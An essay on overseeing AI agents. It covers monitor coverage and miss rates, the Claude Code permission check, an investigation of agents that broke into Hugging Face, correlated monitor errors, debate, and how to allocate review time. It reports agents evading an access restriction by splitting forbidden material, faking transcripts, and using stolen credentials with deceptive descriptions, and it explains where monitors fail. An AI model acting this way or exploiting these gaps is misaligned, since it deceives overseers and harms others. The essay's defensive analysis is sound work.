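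One alert concerned an agent that tried several ways around a restriction after receiving an "Access is denied" error. At one point, it split the forbidden material into small pieces so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

OpenAI does not know how many cases the monitor misses in real use. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but people tend to report the cases that are easiest to notice. If there were, say, 20 reports, the miss rate for cases of that kind could still be as high as 15% by the rule of three. The monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real work.

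A coverage figure also depends on which work is counted. The 99.9% refers to internal coding work, which did not include the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face break-in. The coding sessions that the monitor did not cover are not a random sample, because most used custom or local set-ups.

### How Anthropic's check decides

Anthropic's automated check runs before an action rather than after a session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been on by default since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan.

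Claude can read files and edit those inside the project folder without the check. For other actions, such as running commands, a model makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. In tests on Anthropic employees' real sessions, the fast step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two steps together blocked only 0.4%. However, adding the second step also let more of the dangerous actions through.

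The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Unlike OpenAI's monitor, it does not receive the agent's reasoning or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the reasoning so that the agent's arguments could not lead the check to a bad decision, and the files and web pages because they might contain hostile instructions. A version that included both did worse in Anthropic's test. But without this information, the check sometimes can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

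When the check blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If no user is present, the software ends the session. A persistent agent could still succeed within three attempts. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 43%. The chance is probably lower when the agent repeats the same action, because the check is likely to make the same judgment again.

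### Why the measured miss rates differ so much

The 17% comes from a test on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Other tests gave very different results.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, before improvements | 12% |
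| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| AmPermBench, only actions that the check examined | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all unsafe actions | 81.0% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the check, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the check, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Among those unseen attacks, the improved check caught about half of the ones the original check had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the original had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

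Before those improvements, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test called AmPermBench, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were easy to overstep. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held other people's jobs with similar names. A fixed rule determined which jobs the user had authorised Claude to cancel.

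Claude attempted 142 unsafe actions. The check ignored 51 of these by design because they were edits to files in the project folder. It examined the other 91 (64% coverage) and blocked 27 of those (a 30% recognition rate), so it stopped 19% of all the unsafe actions (0.64 × 0.30).

Anthropic exempts file edits from the check because developers can usually review and reverse a change to code. This exemption is sensible, but it can fail. In the test, the usual command for cancelling a job was sometimes missing, so Claude edited the file that listed the jobs instead. Ji and colleagues found no sign that Claude was trying to avoid the check. Real projects may seldom keep such files in the same folder as their code, so the share of unsafe actions that go unchecked could be much lower in ordinary work.

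Among the actions that the check did examine, the 70% miss rate probably comes mostly from the choice of tasks, which put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic found that when the check missed real actions, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up some code does not give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic had warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

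The check also blocked 32% of the safe actions it examined in AmPermBench, so making it stricter would have stopped even more legitimate work. Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with the check and 38 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ji and colleagues used another Claude model to label the actions, and a person who reviewed 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

It is also hard to judge the final risk from a check's miss rate without knowing how often the agent would go wrong unchecked. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each. The attacks hid instructions in material an agent would read. None worked on three Claude models with the check switched on, but only 0.09% worked on Anthropic's latest models without it, so the check had little to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19.03% with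 full access to 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated review. That review prevented more attacks than the check on Claude did, but more attacks still succeeded.

### Investigating an incident with a model that took part in it

Outside investigators may have to delegate to AI as well. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

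The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and it produced well over a thousand pages. Sol was also one of the models under investigation, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it.

The investigators caught several serious errors. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

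Wijk and colleagues did not notice Sol lying to them, but they were not confident they would have detected a lie. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

The transcripts were also imperfect. In at least 96 of them, agents had faked part of the record by making one command look like another. The examples the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but successful large-scale faking might have left no trace.

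Sampling helped the investigators estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts they received. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts selected by its staff, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators asked for a fuller set. To test it, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an AI agent look for the sender of each. It traced 99 to agents in the new set. From this result and the gaps in the transcripts, the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity.

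The investigators still depended on OpenAI in other ways. They and the company agreed on seven questions, but OpenAI chose which dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR needs good relationships with AI companies, and that the wish not to discourage future invitations affected some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Their openness is reassuring, but Tirole thought that long relationships of this kind could weaken a checker.

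### Shared blind spots

Two AI monitors are much better than one only if they miss different things. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions. If a second monitor catches 90% of what the first misses, the pair catches 99%. But a near-copy of the first might catch only 20% of its misses, so the pair would catch 92%. An older, weaker model that catches 70% of dangerous actions would raise the total to 97% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's.

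AI models rarely make fully independent mistakes, because developers train them on similar text and by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

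Using a different company's model should therefore help, but less than people might hope. OpenAI has several models, including older ones, read each coding session. A company can also vary what each monitor receives. A monitor that reads only actions and one that also reads the chain of thought may make different mistakes, even if both use the same model.

Copies of a model could also collude deliberately, with one leaving a signal in its work and another ignoring any bad action that carried the signal. *AI Control* (2023), by Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, studied this risk with GPT-4 writing programs, some of which contained hidden flaws. It compared two monitors, another copy of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, which was less capable but easier to trust. Developers who use a copy as the monitor can apply Rahman's idea by planting programs with known flaws and checking that the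 monitor reports them. If the monitor can't distinguish planted flaws from real ones, it can't ignore flaws in its copies' work without also failing the test.

### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

Relying on an older model becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their overseers. One approach is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's false claims, so the judge has to compare arguments instead of solving the whole problem.

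In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debates between AI models could help a judge answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without help. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

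Debate may help only in cases like this one, where the judge mainly lacks information. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole question but was worse than the debaters at answering it. Debate had no consistent advantage on these subjects over letting the judge answer alone.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how oversight worsens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the stronger player is expected to win about 91% of games. At that gap, the weaker overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates, but in only 10% of cases where it had to find a flaw the stronger model had hidden in code.

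These were simplified games with models that are now old, so the percentages are not reliable forecasts for current systems. The size of the difference still matters for coding agents, because their monitors often have to find a hidden flaw without a second expert to point it out. OpenAI uses one of its strongest models as its main monitor, which keeps the gap in ability between monitor and agent small but makes the two more likely to share blind spots.

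## How should an overseer with little time spend it?

An overseer should spend each minute where it prevents the most expected loss. This usually means looking closely at a few risky cases and skipping most of the others. But the people or AI agents being overseen can hide misconduct in whatever the overseer always skips, so the overseer should also spend some time on random checks.

### An hour for 425 items

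Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes a day to check the work of a company's AI agents. Today they have produced five deployments (releases of new software to customers), 20 plans for further work and 400 small edits to code. If the reviewer spends *t* minutes on a bad item, the chance of recognising that it is bad is

1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)

where *k* measures how hard that kind of item is to judge. The chance is 63% after *k* minutes and 86% after twice as long. Each extra minute therefore adds less than the one before.

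| Item | Number | Chance of being bad | Loss if bad | *k* | Expected loss per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 5 | 2% | $10,000 | 10 minutes | $200 |
| Plan | 20 | 5% | $500 | 3 minutes | $25 |
| Edit | 400 | 0.1% | $200 | 1 minute | $0.20 |

Without review, the expected loss is $1,580 a day: $1,000 from deployments, $500 from plans and $80 from edits. If the reviewer divides the hour equally, each item gets about 8.5 seconds. That prevents about $14 of loss on deployments, $23 on plans and $11 on edits, or $48 in total.

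To find the best split, compare what a little more time on each item would prevent. For an item with expected loss *E*, the gain per extra minute is

(*E*/*k*) · e^(−*t*/*k*)

This starts at $20 a minute for a deployment, $8.33 for a plan and $0.20 for an edit, and falls as the reviewer keeps reading. The reviewer should begin with the deployments and move on to plans once the gain from deployments has fallen to $8.33 a minute. From then on, the gain should stay equal for both. If *λ* is the gain per minute when the hour runs out, then

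- each deployment gets 10 ln(20/*λ*) minutes
- each plan gets 3 ln(8.33/*λ*) minutes

Five deployments and 20 plans have to fit into 60 minutes, so

50 ln(20/*λ*) + 60 ln(8.33/*λ*) = 60

The solution is *λ* = $7.19. Each deployment gets 10.2 minutes and each plan gets 0.44 minutes, or about 27 seconds. Edits get nothing, because even the first moments spent on one are worth only $0.20 a minute.

| | Equal time | Best split |
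|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented on deployments | $14 | $640 |
| Loss prevented on plans | $23 | $69 |
| Loss prevented on edits | $11 | $0 |
| Total | $48 | $709 |

The ranking matters much more than the exact split. A reviewer who spent 12 minutes on each deployment and ignored everything else would prevent $699. This helps because 27 seconds is probably too short to understand a plan, although even the first few seconds count as useful in the formula.

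By the same calculation, an hour is too little if the reviewer's time costs $2 a minute. The reviewer should continue until another minute would prevent only $2 in losses. That takes about 200 minutes and prevents $1,280 in losses, with still no time spent on edits.

### When the estimates are wrong

Skipping edits can still be the right choice even if the estimates are far off. An edit would be worth some of the hour only if its chance of being bad were above 3.6%, 36 times the estimate, or if a bad one could cost more than about $7,200. Errors in the estimates for the riskiest items matter more. If only 0.5% of deployments were bad, the split above would prevent $229 in losses, while a reviewer who knew the true rate could prevent $329.

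A reviewer who never opens an edit will not find out if the estimate for edits is wrong. The review policy may also make it wrong. The 0.1% describes edits by agents that have no reason to hide anything in them. A harmful change has a 64% chance of being caught in a deployment but no chance in an edit, so a party that knows the policy can move the change into an edit. Similarly, when Olken's village officials expected an audit, they gave more jobs to relatives, which the auditors did not examine.

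Suppose the reviewer therefore spends ten minutes a day checking ten randomly chosen edits for one minute each. The hour of review then prevents about $635 in losses instead of $709, so the random checks cost $74 a day. These checks have only a 1.6% chance of catching any particular bad edit (10/400 × 63%). But if an agent hid one bad edit every day for 200 working days, the reviewer would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. On average, the scheme would run for about 61 days instead of 200.

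Over those 200 days, the random checks cost about $14,800. If the hidden edits did $1,000 of harm a day, the checks would be worth that cost when the chance of such a scheme was above about 11%. At $10,000 of harm a day, the threshold would be about 1%. The checks offer almost no protection against a single disastrous edit.

Random checks also test the estimate. If the reviewer finds no bad edits among the 140 they read in 14 days, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the share of bad edits of 3/(140 × 0.63), or 3.4%. This is just below the 3.6% at which edits would deserve regular attention. The bound assumes that the reviewer recognizes 63% of bad edits, which they can check with planted faults. Random checks may also prevent some misconduct if the overseen party responds to the risk of being caught.

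### Targeted and random inspections

Regulators' experience shows that an overseer can lose a lot by choosing cases at random. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, but compliance rose only slightly. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, the design spread the extra inspections randomly across the group, so the regulator could not choose where they went.

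The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose. The regulator was already inspecting half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten inspections. Duflo and colleagues modeled the regulator's choices and estimated that its chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. That figure comes from simulations based on the experiment, not from a direct comparison.

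This is good evidence against inspecting only at random, but weaker evidence against making a small share of inspections random. The regulator had poor information about pollution, and the researchers used the experiment's random inspections to work out how well the regulator was targeting its visits. An inspectorate that visits only the sites it suspects can't check its targeting this way.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a US OSHA programme that allocated some of its inspections at random. The programme covered workplaces outside construction with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

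The researchers then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing those workplaces. Choosing the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have worked nearly as well.

These two rules can give different answers. Suppose one factory has ten expected injuries and an inspection would prevent 2% of them, while another has four and an inspection would prevent 25%. The first factory is more dangerous, but inspecting it would prevent 0.2 injuries, while inspecting the second would prevent one. The allocation formula makes the same distinction, because it divides expected loss by the difficulty of finding the fault. The simpler rule did nearly as well, which is encouraging because an overseer can usually estimate danger more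 easily than the effect of a visit.

A bad past record is a less reliable guide than either prediction. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an article by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, notes that OSHA tends to favour inspecting workplaces with high past injury rates, which may no longer be the most hazardous. It also acknowledges concerns about fairness and transparency when an algorithm chooses which workplaces to inspect.

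The predicted gains come from past data, and employers might behave differently if OSHA adopted the system. Employers supply much of the injury data, so using it to choose inspections would give them another reason to leave injuries out. Those who worked out that the algorithm rated them as safe might also take less care, which is another argument for keeping some visits random.

### Reading plans instead of single steps

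A reviewer can save time by checking an agent's plan before the work starts. Suppose a plan leads to 20 edits. With the values of *k* above, three minutes on the plan give the same recognition rate as 20 minutes spread over the edits. Reading the plan is therefore the better use of time if at least 15% (3/20) of the possible harm would be visible in it.

Claude Code users often reject plans, but this may mostly reflect their preferences rather than harm they noticed, so it is less clear how much harm is visible in real plans. A plan also can't show whether the agent will follow it. Software can catch some departures, for example by flagging any change to a file that the plan did not mention.

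Some of the benefit may come from sorting out misunderstandings early. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, cite research in which asking clarifying questions before writing code reduced bugs. They suggest that agents look for and ask about cases where two reasonable readings of their instructions lead to different behaviour. They also suggest escalating cases unlike any that a person has judged before. For example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 would ask about its first refund above $1,000. The paper does not measure how many failures these proposals would prevent.

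### Limiting the load and slowing the work

Rules for some safety-critical jobs limit how much one person may review. In the US, no one may screen more than 100 cytology slides, such as cervical smears, in 24 hours. Congress tightened the law in 1988 after newspapers reported that overworked laboratories were missing cancers. Under EU rules, airport screeners should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes without a break.

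The main reason to limit how many permission prompts one person answers is the evidence that attention fades. Suppose the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, 17% early in a session and 5% later, apply to the first and second 50 prompts. One person answering 100 prompts would then catch 11% on average. If a change of reviewer restores attention, which the experiment did not test, two people answering 50 each would catch 17% with the same total effort, but would still miss 83%.

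If the agents proceed without review on cases above the limit, the limit protects the reviewer but not the principal. The alternative is to slow the agents, much as air traffic managers hold aircraft on the ground when the destination airport is too busy.

Suppose a reviewer can finish ten cases an hour and *a* cases arrive each hour at random times. In a standard queueing model, the average time from request to decision is 1/(10 − *a*) hours. That is 30 minutes at eight cases an hour, one hour at nine and two hours at 9.5. At ten or more, the queue keeps growing. A company that wants decisions within half an hour on average therefore has to limit its agents to eight requests an hour.

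Making every action wait for review would waste a lot of work. In the earlier example, a ten-minute review of a deployment prevents about $128 of loss, so a deployment should wait unless the delay costs more than that. Reviewing an edit prevents at most $0.20 of loss, so edits should almost never wait. There is little direct evidence on such rules for AI agents, and the best argument for them at present is this kind of arithmetic.

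### Facts that the overseen party does not supply

Much better evidence supports getting information from someone else, as the IRS does with employers' wage reports and the Gujarat reforms did with independent engineers' readings. Better information can also save the reviewer's time. Suppose an independent record of what each deployment changed lets the reviewer judge it in half the time, so *k* falls from ten minutes to five. The best split of the hour would then prevent $945 instead of $709. Without the record, the reviewer would need about 39 more minutes a day to prevent as much.

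For AI agents, such records include network logs, bank statements and the cloud provider's list of what the agent changed. They have to be stored where the agent cannot edit them, since some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own transcripts. Krentsel and colleagues also warn against relying only on monitoring software that an agent writes for its own program. If the agent misunderstood the task, the monitor may contain the same misunderstanding, so they recommend that operators review these monitors and add independent measurements.

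Setting up these records takes work, but the company does most of it once, and the records save time in every review. They are less useful for judging whether an action was wise. A bank statement shows that an agent paid a supplier, but not whether the company needed the goods.

### Preventing harm instead of reviewing for it

A company can also limit the harm an unreviewed action can do. Krentsel and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access that a task requires and running their code in isolation. When nobody is available to answer a question, they would limit the agent to actions that can be undone, such as work on a copy of the system. A person would have to approve actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

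They also recommend releasing software in stages. Developers first test a new version on simulated or recorded traffic, then run it alongside the old one without affecting users. They then release it to a small group of users and finally to everyone, with a tested way to return to the old version.

Suppose 80% of faults show up in the small group, where a fault costs $500 instead of $10,000. A bad deployment then costs $2,400 on average (0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $10,000), and the expected daily loss from the five deployments falls from $1,000 to $240. Staging prevents $760 of loss without using any of the reviewer's time, which is more than the reviewer could prevent before with the best use of the whole hour. The reviewer can now spend most of the hour on plans and prevent about $327 more.

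The break-ins of July 2026 give some support to this approach. Krentsel and colleagues argue that blocking the agents' access to the internet and to credentials for live systems would have contained them. They made this judgment in hindsight, but these are ordinary security measures, and using them would not have required anyone to recognise an agent's intentions.

Restrictions also make agents less useful. An agent that can't send email can't handle anyone's correspondence, and someone has to decide on each exception. Some actions, such as publishing private data, have no safe trial version. Even a reversible action does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time. Backups kept for 30 days, for example, may not help against the hidden edits above, which random checks took 61 days on average to stop.

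### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law also puts prevention before human review. The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring, education and justice, and in some regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 9, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks that remain, and finally provides information and, where appropriate, training. The full text is in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

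Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
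- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

When a system identifies people remotely, such as by facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

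*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. It also points to Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

The rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

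| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already in use on the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. The amendments also softened a separate duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

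Many AI agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, which depends on their intended use. A general coding agent would usually not be high-risk. They also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people.

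### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because officials and the public believe somebody is catching the mistakes. Agencies and vendors can also blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

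There is a lot of evidence for the first flaw, including the experiments with permission prompts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose a knee injury from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help, so their expertise did not protect them from it. Darapaneni and colleagues report that the problem is worst where people handle many cases, which is also where organisations most want to use AI.

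The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) counts public trust among the benefits of Article 14, because people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a person is involved. It also links oversight to dignity and accountability. If people's trust rises whether or not the overseer can catch mistakes, that supports Green's concern, but it doesn't show that governments adopt worse algorithms as a result.

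Better conditions may make people better overseers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that oversight needs subject experts or people trained to detect AI failures, and examines how the user interface can support them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into practical questions for employers, such as whether more than one person reviews each case and whether the system suspends itself when risk passes a set threshold. But an employer could adopt all of these measures and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

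People sometimes correct a faulty system. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose software had shown some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They also had other information about the families, so they did not have to judge the score by itself. But a high rate of overrides does not by itself show good oversight. Darapaneni and colleagues describe research on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

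Green accepts that simply removing human oversight would not solve the problem, and proposes putting the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. This would take longer than naming a responsible employee, but most of the work would come before the system starts making decisions, when it is easiest to stop.

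Article 14 could include part of this proposal. It already requires oversight to be effective and in proportion to the risk, but it does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate their systems are. Lawmakers could add a similar duty to declare how accurate the overseers are, as measured with planted errors. A regulator would then have to decide what to do about a system whose overseers caught only 14% of the planted errors.
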